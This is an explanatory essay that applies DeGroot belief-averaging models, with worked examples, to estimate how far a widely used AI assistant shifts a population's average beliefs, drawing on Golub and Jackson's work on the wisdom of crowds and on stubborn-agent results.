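# Can models of belief averaging predict how far a widely used AI assistant shifts a population's beliefs?

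## How beliefs spread when people average what they hear

Models of belief averaging describe mathematically how opinions spread through a group. Each person hears the beliefs of some other people and replaces their own with a weighted average of those beliefs and their own, and the process repeats. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known version in 1974, and researchers in several fields have since used it to work out whose opinions most influence the group. An AI assistant can reach an unusually large number of people. ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If a population of that size consults the same assistant, how far do people's beliefs move towards the AI's position, meaning the belief that the assistant's outputs lean towards on a given question?

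An answer needs a unit. The *pull* of an AI is the fraction of the distance between the population's average belief without the AI and the AI's position that the population ends up covering:

pull = (average belief with the AI − average belief without it) ÷ (AI's position − average belief without it)

Suppose people left to themselves would put the chance of a recession next year at 40% on average, and the assistant's answers lean towards 80%. If the average is 50% after people use the assistant, it has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the assistant's position, so the pull is 0.25. A pull of 0 means the assistant made no difference to the average, and a pull of 1 means the average reached the assistant's position. The pull can be negative if people react against what they read, and it is undefined if the population already agrees with the assistant, because there is no distance to cover.

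In averaging models, an assistant's effect on a population's beliefs depends on more than its number of users, even if it has a billion. It also depends on how much weight users give the assistant, how firmly they hold the views they started with, and whether the assistant changes in response to them.

### The averaging rule

The idea predates DeGroot's work. In 1956 the psychologist John French described influence in terms of opposing forces, and the mathematician Frank Harary restated and extended the theory in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). When B tries to persuade A, one force pulls A towards B's opinion and another pulls A back towards A's original opinion. Each force is proportional to A's distance from the opinion it pulls towards, and A comes to rest where the two balance. If a and b are the original opinions of A and B, u is the strength of A's resistance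 and v is the strength of B's power over A, then the resting point x satisfies u(x − a) = v(b − x). This gives x = (ua + vb)/(u + v), a weighted average of the two opinions. French's main theorems assumed that all the strengths were equal, so a person with one persuader moves halfway to the persuader's opinion. Harary let people differ in how strongly they resist.

DeGroot's rule allows any weights at all. List everyone's belief at time t in a column x(t). Then draw up a weight matrix T, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's belief, with an entry for the weight person i gives to their own. The next round of beliefs is

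x(t+1) = T x(t)

and everyone updates at the same moment. Every row of T sums to one. Weight is therefore a budget: a person who starts giving some to an assistant must take it from friends, from newspapers or from their own prior opinion. It also follows that nobody's new belief can lie outside the range of the beliefs they have just averaged. A group in which discussion drives everyone to a more extreme view than any member began with cannot occur under this rule.

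In these models, a belief is a number, such as a probability, an estimate of some quantity, or a position on a scale from opposition to support. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, take it to lie between 0 and 1 for convenience, and note that the same mathematics covers behaviour that people adjust to match their neighbours'. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, distinguish continuous models like these from discrete ones such as the voter model, where each person holds one of two opinions and copies a randomly chosen neighbour. A belief's number doesn't show how sure the person is. Someone who has studied a question for years and someone who has barely thought about it may both hold 0.5, and the averaging rule treats their beliefs identically unless the weights differ.

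### Three people reach agreement

Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a lecture for students at MIT, works through a group small enough to follow by hand. Their weights are these:

| Listener | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Weight on person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Person 1 starts with a belief of 1, and the other two start at 0. In the first round person 1 averages 1, 0 and 0 and arrives at 1/3. Person 2 gives half the weight to person 1 and arrives at 1/2. Person 3 does not listen to person 1, hears only zeros, and stays at 0. In the second round person 1 averages 1/3, 1/2 and 0, which gives 5/18. Person 2 takes the midpoint of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12, and person 3 finally moves, to a quarter of 1/2, or 1/8. Person 1's opinion has reached person 3 through person 2. Carrying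 on in the same way gives:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.347 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.254 |
| Without end | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

From the second round on, the gap between the beliefs of persons 2 and 3 roughly halves each round, and all three people's beliefs approach 3/11, the consensus.

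The group's average belief moved from 1/3 to 3/11 without any outside influence. Averaging alone can shift a population's mean when some people's starting beliefs count for more than others'. The definition of pull therefore compares the population's beliefs with what they would have been without the AI. Comparing beliefs before and after the assistant arrived would wrongly attribute that drift to the assistant.

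### When agreement fails

Some tables of weights don't lead to a consensus, but a consensus is guaranteed from any starting beliefs if the network is both strongly connected and aperiodic. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) defines a network as strongly connected if a chain of links leads from every node to every other. A network is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every closed loop in it.

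The second condition rules out beliefs that cycle forever. For example, two people who each adopt the other's belief and ignore their own will swap beliefs forever. Wolitzky gives a three-person example in which person 1 listens equally to the other two, and they listen only to person 1. If their beliefs start at 1, 0, 0, they move to 0, 1, 1 and then back again. In a strongly connected network, one person who gives some weight to their own previous belief is enough to prevent such cycles, so the condition is mild. French's version meets it automatically because everyone in it is a little resistant to changing their belief.

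Under the first condition, beliefs can stop changing only when everyone holds the same one. Suppose they had stopped but still differed. The people with the lowest belief would be averaging beliefs at least as high as their own, and because a chain of listening connects each person to every other, at least one of them would be listening to someone with a higher belief. That person's belief would then rise, so beliefs would not have stopped changing.

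A group can reach agreement without being strongly connected, but then some members' opinions have no effect on the outcome. Harary's chapter in Cartwright explains this with the "power subgroup", a set of people who all influence one another, directly or through others, and whom nobody outside the set influences. If a group has exactly one power subgroup, everyone ends up with the view that subgroup settles on. In one of French's examples, the power subgroup is a single person, A, who listens to nobody else. B and C each average their own opinion with A's, and D averages their own with B's and C's. After three rounds, A's opinion makes up 7/8 of what B and C believe and 11/18 of what D believes, though D never hears from A directly. With more rounds, A's share approaches 100% for all three. If a group has two power subgroups that disagree, there is no consensus, and a person influenced by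 both ends up somewhere in between.

### Whose starting belief counts

The consensus is always a weighted average of people's starting beliefs. Each person's weight is their influence, the share of the consensus that comes from their starting belief. The weights sum to one and form the influence vector s. Network theorists call this influence eigenvector centrality.

Finding it takes one observation. The group reaches the same consensus whether one starts the clock at round 0 or at round 1, because round 1 is merely a later point on the same path. So s must give the same result when applied to x(0) and to T x(0), whatever x(0) happens to be, and that is possible only if

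s = sT

Written out for Wolitzky's three people, with one equation for each column of the table:

- s₁ = ⅓s₁ + ½s₂
- s₂ = ⅓s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃
- s₃ = ⅓s₁ + ¾s₃

The first equation gives s₂ = (4/3)s₁, and the third gives s₃ = (4/3)s₁. Since the three entries must sum to one, s = (3/11, 4/11, 4/11). Starting beliefs of 1, 0 and 0 therefore lead to a shared belief of 3/11, which is consistent with the table of rounds. The vector does not depend on the starting beliefs, so the same weights can be used for any others. If the three people had started at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, they would have agreed on (3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.9)/11 = 0.6.

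Person 3 has more influence than person 1, which is a little surprising because only one other person listens to person 3, with a weight of 1/3. Rearranging the equations shows why. A person's influence equals the attention they receive from others divided by the weight they give to others. The attention from each listener is that listener's weight multiplied by the listener's own influence. Person 3 receives ⅓ × 3/11 = 1/11 and gives others a weight of only 1/4, so their influence is 1/11 divided by 1/4, or 4/11. If person 3 moved another quarter of their weight from themselves to person 2, their influence would drop to 2/9. Being slow to change considerably increases a person's influence in this model, which will matter for an assistant whose outputs barely respond to its users.

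By the same arithmetic, being heard by influential people counts for more than being heard by many. Golub and Jackson give an example in which person 1 splits their attention equally between persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. Person 2 has two listeners, who give a total weight of 1.5, while person 1 has one listener, who gives a weight of 1. Persons 1 and 2 nonetheless have equal influence, at 2/5 each, and person 3 has the remaining 1/5. Person 1's only listener has an influence of 2/5 and passes all of it on. Person 2 receives half of person 1's 2/5 and all of person 3's 1/5, which also adds up to 2/5.

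A commentator might have a thousand devoted followers, with nobody else listening to any of them. Each follower's influence is then zero, so the thousand add nothing to the commentator's influence, whereas one attentive listener at the centre of the network would add something. PageRank, the measure behind Google's ranking of web pages, has a similar basis, because it gives more weight to a link from a page that itself attracts important links.

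If every tie runs both ways and everyone divides their attention equally among their neighbours, a person's influence is their number of neighbours divided by the sum of everyone's neighbour counts. Everyone has equal influence exactly when each column of T sums to one, as each row does, so that each person receives as much weight in total as they give. A node that hundreds of millions of people consult will violate that condition unless they give it almost no weight. Golub and Jackson studied how such a node affects the accuracy of a large population's consensus, and found that accuracy depends on whether the greatest influence in the network shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

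Influence and pull are closely related. Add an AI to the network as one more node, with influence s_AI, a starting belief equal to its position ν, and weights that still lead to a consensus. The new consensus is

s_AI × ν + (1 − s_AI) × m

where m is the average of the people's starting beliefs, weighted by their influence relative to one another. If the AI's arrival leaves those relative influences alone, then m is also what people would have agreed on without it, and the pull is exactly s_AI. If the AI's outputs respond more to some people than to others, it changes people's relative influence as well, and pull and influence come apart. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) analyses a DeGroot network with an AI of this sort added to it.

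### What the rule leaves out

Golub and Jackson call the model a "useful and tractable first approximation", and experimenters have tested how accurate it is. Some of the model's omissions are clear from its equation.

The model assumes that no new evidence arrives after round 0. Each later round only averages the beliefs people already hold, so the rule x(t+1) = T x(t) can't represent a clinical trial that reports halfway through. The rule also doesn't distinguish an assistant that passes on a fact its users lacked from one that passes on an opinion, because it represents both as a number with a weight.

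The weight a person gives each source also never changes. Someone who has caught a source in error a hundred times gives it the same weight in round 101 as in round 1. Wolitzky describes several variants that relax this rule. In one, people trust their own belief more as time goes on. In another, they ignore anyone whose belief is too far from their own, and the group can then split into camps that each reach a separate consensus. In a third, most people start with no opinion and adopt that of whoever reaches them first, which gives early sources extra influence. This seems to fit many cases where people ask an assistant a question because they have no view yet. In a fourth, called anchoring, people can keep some weight on their original belief in every round.

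People in the model ignore where a belief came from, and this is the omission that bears most directly on AI. Averaging can be perfectly rational for a single round. If each person begins with an independent estimate of the truth, with errors that follow the bell curve, the best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is DeGroot's rule with suitable weights. From the second round on, the estimates are no longer independent, and people who keep averaging in the same way count some information twice. In Wolitzky's group, this happens as early as round 2, when person 1 holds a belief of 5/18. All of it comes from person 1's own starting opinion. Person 1 kept 2/18, and the other 3/18 is the same opinion coming back from person 2, which person 1 treats as new information. Similarly, someone who reads an assistant's answer and then hears it from three friends who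 asked the same assistant will count it as four separate opinions.

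## When one node keeps its influence in a very large population

People who count the same opinion several times can still reach an accurate consensus, as long as the repetition doesn't favour any one person's opinion too heavily. Golub and Jackson worked out where that threshold lies as a population grows without limit. Their result can be used to check whether an AI that everyone consults would stop a very large population from finding the truth.

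### The condition for a wise crowd

Suppose a question has a true answer μ between 0 and 1, and each person starts with a belief equal to μ plus an error. The errors are independent and each has mean zero, so nobody's belief is systematically too high or too low. Each error has a variance of at least a fixed σ² > 0, so nobody starts out knowing the answer almost perfectly. Everyone then follows DeGroot's rule until they agree.

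Golub and Jackson consider a sequence of such networks, one for each population size n. They call the sequence *wise* if, as n grows, the probability that the consensus misses μ by more than any given margin falls to zero. They prove that a sequence is wise if and only if the influence of each network's most influential member shrinks to zero as n grows.

The proof rests on the variance of a weighted average. With people's influence as the weights and independent errors, the variance of the consensus is Σ sᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of person i's error. A belief between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. If s_max is the largest influence in the network, then sᵢ² is never more than s_max × sᵢ, and since all the influences sum to one,

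variance of the consensus ≤ ¼ Σ sᵢ² ≤ ¼ s_max Σ sᵢ = ¼ s_max

When s_max goes to zero, so does the variance, and a quantity with a tiny variance is rarely far from its mean, which here is μ. Conversely, if one person's influence never falls below some positive level s, that person's error alone contributes at least s²σ² to the variance at every population size. Other people's errors are independent of it, so they can't reliably cancel it.

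For example, suppose people's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a million people have equal influence, the standard deviation of the consensus is 0.02 points. If one person has 10% of the influence and the others share the rest equally, it is about 2 points, and adding another hundred million people would barely reduce it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that exchange opinions, measures the loss of accuracy with the effective sample size, 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ². This is the number of independent opinions whose plain average would be as accurate as the consensus. It is a million in the first case and about 100 in the second.

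The condition is easiest to apply when all ties are mutual and equally weighted. A node's influence is then proportional to its number of ties, so the crowd is wise if and only if the largest number of ties held by any node, divided by the sum of everyone's ties, goes to zero as the population grows.

### Prominent groups

A small group can mislead a large population in the same way as one person. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some weight, directly or through other people over several rounds. A prominent group can mislead the population if it stays small as the population grows and the minimum weight it receives, α, does not shrink. Golub and Jackson showed that a sequence of networks is wise if and only if it contains no such group.

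One line of algebra shows why these groups are a problem. Let s_B be the group's combined influence, so that everyone else has 1 − s_B between them. The others pass on at least a fraction α of their influence to the group, so s_B is at least α(1 − s_B). Rearranging gives

s_B ≥ α / (1 + α)

If everyone outside a group gives it at least 10% of their weight, the group has at least 9.1% of the influence. If the group has no more than ten members, at least one of them has at least 0.91%. Neither minimum shrinks as the population grows.

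That is only a minimum, and a group that pays little attention to others can have far more influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a leader gives a total weight of δ to all the followers and keeps the rest for itself. Each follower gives the leader a weight of w and keeps the rest. The leader's influence is w/(w + δ), whatever the number of followers. If w and δ are both 1%, the leader has half of the influence even though each follower gives it little weight, because it gives the followers just as little weight in total.

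A person can also have a lot of influence when few people listen to them directly. Golub and Jackson describe a long chain in which each person gives 90% of their weight to the person before them and 10% to the person after. The first person, with nobody before them, keeps the 90% for themselves. Only the second person listens to the first directly, but opinions spread mostly from the start of the chain towards the end, so the first person has about 8/9 of the total influence however long the chain is.

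Golub and Jackson found two conditions that together rule out such cases. The first, balance, requires that no small group receive vastly more weight from everyone else than it gives back. The ratio of weight received to weight given must stay bounded as the population grows, for all groups up to a size limit that also grows, however slowly. The leader with many followers violates this condition. The second, minimal out-dispersion, requires any sufficiently large group of fixed size to give at least some minimum weight to any set of people that makes up nearly all of society. The chain satisfies balance but violates minimal out-dispersion, because the people at its start give no weight to almost everyone else.

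A person's influence depends on how much weight others give their opinion and how influential those others are. If a few people kept a lasting share of the influence, the many others would each have very little. Balance limits how much attention the few can receive from those others, so that attention isn't enough to sustain their influence. The few also can't sustain it by listening only to one another, because minimal out-dispersion requires them to give some of their weight to the wider society.

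These conditions guarantee wisdom, but a network can be wise without meeting them. For instance, if the weight each follower gives the leader falls in proportion to 1/√n, the leader's influence goes to zero even though the total attention the leader receives keeps growing. Golub (2025) writes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that nobody has yet found conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret. The test for prominent groups is exact, but it may require tracing weights through any number of rounds, so he considers it useful mainly for showing quickly that a network is not wise.

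How quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they agree on the truth. If everyone weights everyone equally, they agree after one round, and a large population is accurate. If everyone gives all their weight to the same person, they also agree after one round, but they adopt that person's opinion, including any errors. If people in a large population keep nearly all their weight on their own beliefs and spread the rest equally, they will become accurate but can take an extremely long time. If they give the rest to one person instead, they also converge slowly, and they end up with that person's errors.

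### An AI tied to everyone

Take n people who each have d friends, with all ties mutual and equally weighted. Everyone has the same influence, 1/n, so the crowd is wise. Now add an AI that everyone consults, and let it average all its users' beliefs equally. Each person has d + 1 ties and the AI has n, which makes n(d + 1) + n = n(d + 2) in total. The AI's influence is therefore

n / [n(d + 2)] = 1 / (d + 2)

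The AI's influence does not depend on the size of the population. If each person has ten friends, its influence is 1/12, or 8.3%, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Each person has gained only one tie, but all of these ties lead to the AI. The crowd is therefore no longer wise in Golub and Jackson's sense. As n grows, the crowd's effective sample size approaches (d + 2)², which is 144 for ten friends, so even a billion people would reach a consensus no more accurate than the plain average of 144 independent opinions.

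In this network, the AI doesn't change people's influence relative to one another, so its pull is also 1/12. If people would have settled on a 40% chance of a recession without the AI, and the AI starts at 80%, they settle on 43.3% instead. The shift is modest, but an error of this kind doesn't average out as more people join.

The AI's influence depends on what share of the population uses it and how many friends each person listens to. If a fraction q of people consult the AI and each person has d friends, its influence is q/(d + 2q). With 10 friends each, that is 4.5% when half the population uses the AI and about 1% when a tenth does. An AI that everyone uses would have less than 1% influence only if each person had at least 99 friends and gave each of them as much weight as the AI.

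The AI also makes people agree faster. Everyone takes 1/11 of their belief from the same source, so the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs among the users shrinks by at least 1/11 each round. After 25 rounds, less than a tenth of the gap remains, even between communities with hardly any contact. This rapid agreement is not a sign that people have found the truth.

The calculation assumes that in every round the AI replaces its previous output with its users' average belief. Its influence is then 1/12, the minimum that the formula for prominent groups gives for an AI that everyone weights at 1/11. An AI that responds less to its users has more influence. The formula for the leader and followers shows how much more, and it holds for any pattern of friendships as long as everyone gives the AI the same weight. If the AI puts a tenth of its weight on its users and the rest on its previous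 output, its influence is 48%, and this figure approaches 100% as the weight on its users approaches zero.

### An AI that knows more than its users

An influential AI is less of a problem if it is well informed. Golub and Jackson make an exception for opinion-makers whose information dominates that of the rest of society. Suppose the AI's starting belief is unbiased and as accurate as the average of 100 people's independent opinions. With an influence of 1/12, the AI makes the consensus more accurate than it would be without the AI in populations of up to 2,300 people, and less accurate in larger ones.

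This calculation depends heavily on people's errors being independent, but people read the same newspapers and share the same misconceptions. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the plain average of a billion opinions is no more accurate than that of ten independent ones. The AI from the last example would then improve the consensus at any population size, provided its errors were unrelated to its users'. The gain would be smaller if the AI had learned the same misconceptions from what people write.

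Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, analyse averaging when starting opinions are correlated and find that the most accurate consensus may require some people to have negative influence. This makes sense if one person tends to make the same errors as a better-informed person, but larger ones, because the difference between their opinions indicates which way the better-informed person is wrong. Ordinary averaging can't use this information because its weights are never negative.

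The result also depends on whether the AI has a starting belief of its own. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, the AI's first output is instead a weighted average of its users' starting beliefs. If it weights them all equally in the network with d friends each, the consensus is the average of everyone's starting beliefs, and the crowd is wise again even though everyone still consults the same AI. If it draws on only a hundred people, those hundred share its 8.3% of the influence at any population size, and the crowd is not wise. Universal use therefore makes a crowd unwise only if it gives lasting influence to the AI's own starting belief or to those of a few people.

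Liu and colleagues found something similar in groups of language models. They placed a confidently wrong model at the hub of the network and limited how many sources the other models took in. When the models attended only to the most prominent sources, the group adopted the hub's wrong answer at every size tested. But the groups had only 6 to 24 members, so the experiment is weak evidence about very large populations.

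All these results assume fixed weights. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) presents a model in which the weights are not fixed. In that model, a person's influence depends much more on the quality of their information than on their number of neighbours. If people weighted an AI in that way, its influence would depend more on its accuracy than on how many people use it.

### When most people start with no opinion

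Golub and Jackson assume that everyone has an opinion at the start. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) changes the model so that only some people start with an opinion, and the rest say nothing until they hear one. In each round, people take the simple average of the opinions they can hear, including their own if they have one. Someone with no opinion who hears just one therefore adopts it unchanged.

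Opinions now spread in two overlapping phases. They first pass to people who have none, and averaging starts once people with different opinions meet. By then, some of the original opinions have many more holders than others. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a person's influence is roughly the share of all ties that belong to people who first heard of the matter from that person, directly or through others. Having many friends adds less influence if those friends have already heard of the matter from someone else.

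A network that is wise when everyone starts with an opinion can fail badly when few people do. Banerjee and colleagues constructed one from a branching tree whose outermost tips connect to a very long ring. Nobody has more than three ties, so no one is disproportionately popular. If a few random people start with opinions, they will almost certainly all be on the ring. The opinion of the person nearest a connection to the tree crosses the tree and reaches the rest of the ring before the others' opinions have travelled far. As the network grows, that person's influence approaches 100%.

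Real networks seem to be less extreme. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the process on maps of who exchanges advice with whom in 75 Indian villages, which had 216 households on average. When they gave opinions to random households, the consensus was as accurate as if 22.4% of those opinions had been discarded. The loss rose to 34.4% when the households with opinions were clustered in a few parts of the village.

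An AI that everyone consults has an even better position than the person nearest the spoke, because it is one step from everybody. Suppose there are 1,000 people with ten friends each, and all of them also consult an AI. Only ten people start with an opinion, which is 0, and the AI starts at 1. The ten aren't friends with one another and have no friends in common. The AI follows the same rule as the people. In the first round:

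- The 890 people who have no informed friend hear only the AI, and adopt 1.
- The 100 friends of the informed people hear a 0 and a 1, and adopt 0.5.
- The ten informed people average their own 0 with the AI's 1, and move to 0.5.
- The AI averages its own 1 with ten zeros, and falls to 1/11.

Now everyone has an opinion, and ordinary averaging with mutual, equal ties takes over. Counting the tie to themselves, each person has 12 ties and the AI has 1,001, for a total of 13,001. The consensus is

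[12 × (890 × 1 + 110 × 0.5) + 1,001 × 1/11] / 13,001 = 0.88

Without the AI, the ten people's opinion would have spread to everyone and the consensus would have been 0, so the AI's pull is 0.88. The same calculation with other numbers of informed people gives:

| People who start with an opinion | AI's pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.67 |
| All 1,000 | 0.08 |

The AI in this example is as responsive to users as it could be. It gives up most of its initial position in the first round, but by then 890 people have adopted that position, and they pass it on to one another and back to the AI. Responding to users does little to limit an AI's influence if most of them got their opinion from it.

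The AI's pull depends heavily on the order of events. It would have been 0.08 if the ten people's opinion had reached everyone before the AI became available. The example also assumes that everyone consults the AI at once and that people with no opinion accept its answer in full. Both assumptions make the pull larger. Even so, an AI's pull is probably much greater on a newly approved drug that few people have heard of than on a question like the death penalty, which most users had views on long before they asked an assistant.

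## What happens when the AI does not learn from its users

In the network where everyone has ten friends, the AI's influence was only 1/12 because its output moved all the way to its users' average belief in every round. An assistant has more influence than that if its developer rarely updates it, or updates it on material that doesn't reflect what users believe. If users' beliefs never affect the AI, DeGroot's rule predicts that everyone will end up at the AI's position, however little weight they give it. That prediction is hard to believe, and it assumes that no other source is equally immovable and that people keep no attachment to the views they started with.

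### Influence grows with persistence

Let β be the AI weight, the weight a person gives to the AI's output in one round, and suppose for now that everyone has the same β. Let ρ be the AI's persistence, the weight its next output gives to its present one. Then

- a person's next belief = (1 − β) × (weighted average of the people they listen to) + β × (the AI's output)
- the AI's next output = ρ × (its present output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of its users' beliefs)

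*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* uses the same two equations, but the AI starts with its own belief, equal to its position ν.

The AI is one more node in the network, so s = sT gives its influence. In the AI's column of the weight matrix, the entry for the AI itself is ρ and the entry for every person is β. People's influences add up to 1 − s_AI, so

s_AI = ρ s_AI + β(1 − s_AI)

and therefore

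s_AI = β / (β + 1 − ρ)

This is the leader-and-followers formula again, with 1 − ρ as the weight the leader gives the followers. The pattern of friendships doesn't appear in it. If everyone gives the AI 5% of their weight, its influence is:

| AI persistence (ρ) | AI's influence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |

One way to see why is to follow the gap between the AI's output and people's average belief. Each round, people close a fraction β of the gap from their side and the AI closes a fraction 1 − ρ from its side. They meet at a point that divides the original gap in the ratio β to 1 − ρ. If the AI moves a fifth as fast as its users do, they cover five-sixths of the distance. (This is exact if the AI weights people in proportion to their influence and the average does the same. The AI then leaves their relative influence alone, so its influence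 is also its pull.)

A small β therefore does little by itself to limit the AI's influence. At β = 1% and ρ = 0.999, the AI's influence is 91%. Each person gives 99% of their weight to people, but those people have been moving towards the AI too.

### An AI that never moves

At ρ = 1 the AI is a fixed node, which much of the literature calls a stubborn agent. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026) point out in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* that most earlier models of digital platforms treat the platform as static in this way. A fixed AI is like person A in French's example, who listened to nobody and whose opinion everyone eventually adopted.

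The path to that outcome has a simple form. In every round, each person replaces a fraction β of their belief with ν and otherwise averages as they would have done anyway. After t rounds, a person's belief is

[1 − (1 − β)^t] × ν + (1 − β)^t × (what they would have believed in that round without the AI)

The pull after t rounds is 1 − (1 − β)^t, in any network and from any starting beliefs. For every β above zero, it approaches 1 as t grows. The weight people give a fixed AI and the number of people who use it determine how fast the population moves, but not where it ends up. The pull reaches one half after about 69 rounds if β is 1%, and about 14 if β is 5%.

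The model does not fix the length of a round. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, allow time periods that "need not be of equal length". Sixty-nine rounds take about ten weeks if a round is a day, and nearly six years if it is a month. In six years the developer will probably have replaced the assistant, perhaps with one that has a different position. On many questions a person consults an assistant only once, and the direct effect of a single consultation is just β. A prediction of 100% applies to people who keep returning to the same question, hear the same answer, and give it the same weight every time.

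Suppose instead that people become harder to move with each round, so that the weight they give the AI in round t is β_t. The pull is then 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)…, which approaches 1 only if the weights add up to infinity. If β starts at 5% and falls in proportion to 1/t, the sum is infinite and the pull still approaches 1, but it takes more than half a million rounds to reach 50%. If β starts at 5% and halves each round, the pull levels off at 9.7%. *Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter, 2018) proved a related result for social media users who grow more stubborn with time: their opinions can still converge to an equilibrium when the network contains nodes with fixed opinions.

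### When influential people use it more

Real users differ in how much they rely on an assistant. If person i gives it a weight of β_i, the same column of the weight matrix gives

s_AI = (s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + … + s_nβ_n) / (1 − ρ)

where each s_i is that person's influence once the AI is in the network. (At ρ = 1 the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because a fixed AI that reaches everyone leaves them no influence.) A user adds to the AI's influence in proportion to their own, so it matters who the users are.

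Suppose a tenth of the population forms a core of journalists, teachers and other people whom many listen to. Of the weight that core members give to people, 90% goes to the core and 10% to everyone else. The other nine-tenths of the population split theirs equally between the core and one another. Without an AI, the core has five-sixths of the influence. Now add an AI with ρ = 0.95 that learns from everybody equally, and let its users give it 5% of their weight:

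| Who uses the AI | AI's influence | Rounds to halve the remaining distance, if the AI is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 14 |
| Only the core (10% of people) | 44% | 16 |
| Only the others (90% of people) | 15% | 85 |

With a ninth as many users, the AI has three times the influence. If both groups start with the same average belief, the AI's pull equals its influence in each case.

Influential people might also change how much weight others give the AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in simulations that people who learned from their own experience relied on AI no more than usual, even when the network's hubs had extreme trust in it. Hubs changed overall reliance only when they passed on shared beliefs that led others to switch between checking an AI's answer and simply using it. The formula above requires only that influential users pass on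 their opinions about the question itself, not that they change how much others rely on the AI.

### An AI that listens to a few people

An assistant that learns a little from its users can still behave almost like one that never does. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies "forceful" agents, who sway others without moving much themselves. People in the model meet in pairs at random. When two ordinary people meet, they usually both adopt the midpoint of their beliefs. Someone swayed by a forceful agent keeps at most half of their own belief and takes the rest from the agent, whose belief does not change. The model assumes that even forceful agents are occasionally influenced by someone else's opinion.

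Under that assumption, the society always reaches a consensus, though its value depends on the order in which people meet. Without forceful agents, the consensus is exactly the average of everyone's starting belief. With them, people's influence on the consensus can be more unequal when there is more one-sided influence, and less unequal when opinions mix faster. Mixing matters because it exposes forceful agents to moderating views from across the society before their own have spread far. In a clustered society, they mostly hear their own views repeated by people they have already influenced.

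In an example with six people in two clusters of three, a forceful agent's effect on influence depends heavily on which cluster it sways someone in. When an agent in the left cluster sways someone in the right cluster, each person on the left ends up with 25% more influence than an equal share, and each person on the right with 25% less. The agent's neighbours gain as much as the agent does because their opinions reach the other side through it. When the agent instead sways someone in its own cluster, its influence rises by 18%, that person's falls by 18%, and the other four are unaffected. An AI that learned from one community and advised everyone would, as in the first case, give influence to that whole community, including members who never used it.

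Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi also found that if a fixed number of forceful agents each sway a fixed number of people, their excess influence vanishes as a well-mixed society grows. This result doesn't cover a widely used assistant, because the number of people it sways grows with the society.

### Rival assistants

Two fixed nodes with different positions can't both bring the whole population to their own positions. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) analyzes a model in which people also meet one at a time and at random, but some agents are stubborn and never change their beliefs. If all the stubborn agents who reach a person, directly or through others, hold the same belief, the person converges to it. If they hold different beliefs, the person's belief fluctuates forever and never settles into agreement with anyone else's.

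In the simplest case, one person meets two sources equally often, and the sources' beliefs are fixed at 0 and 1. If the person moves halfway to the source's belief at each meeting, their own belief eventually becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they move only 5% of the way, it stays closer to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Under DeGroot's rule, everyone hears all their sources in every round, so these fluctuations disappear and each person's belief settles at its long-run average, though people can still end up with different beliefs.

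Acemoglu, Como and colleagues found those averages using a random walk that traces opinions backwards. The walk starts at a person and moves to one of their sources, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. It repeats this step from each new source until it reaches a fixed node. The probability that the walk ends at a given fixed node is that node's share of the person's long-run average belief. People's starting beliefs don't affect this average, because the walk never ends at an ordinary person.

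If everyone gives a weight of β₁ to one assistant and β₂ to another, every walk finishes at the first with probability β₁/(β₁ + β₂). Under DeGroot's rule, the population then agrees on the average of the two positions, weighted by β₁ and β₂. The same calculation applies to an AI and fixed human sources, such as a party line or a religious doctrine. If those sources agree with one another and have a combined weight of γ, the AI's pull is β/(β + γ). For example, if a fixed AI has a weight of 5% and these sources have a combined weight of 5%, the AI's pull is only 50%.

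Lasting disagreement appears when different people use different assistants. Suppose half the population gives 5% of its weight to an assistant at 0 on a scale of 100, and the other half gives 5% to one at 100. If people split their remaining weight evenly between the two halves, the halves' average beliefs end up only 5 points apart. If people give 10% of their remaining weight to the other half, the gap is 21 points, and if they give it 1%, the gap is 72. In an example from Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, two groups of 50 are joined by one tie, and each group has one node whose belief is fixed. Nearly everyone's average belief is then a mix of the two fixed beliefs, with 98% of the weight on the one in their own group.

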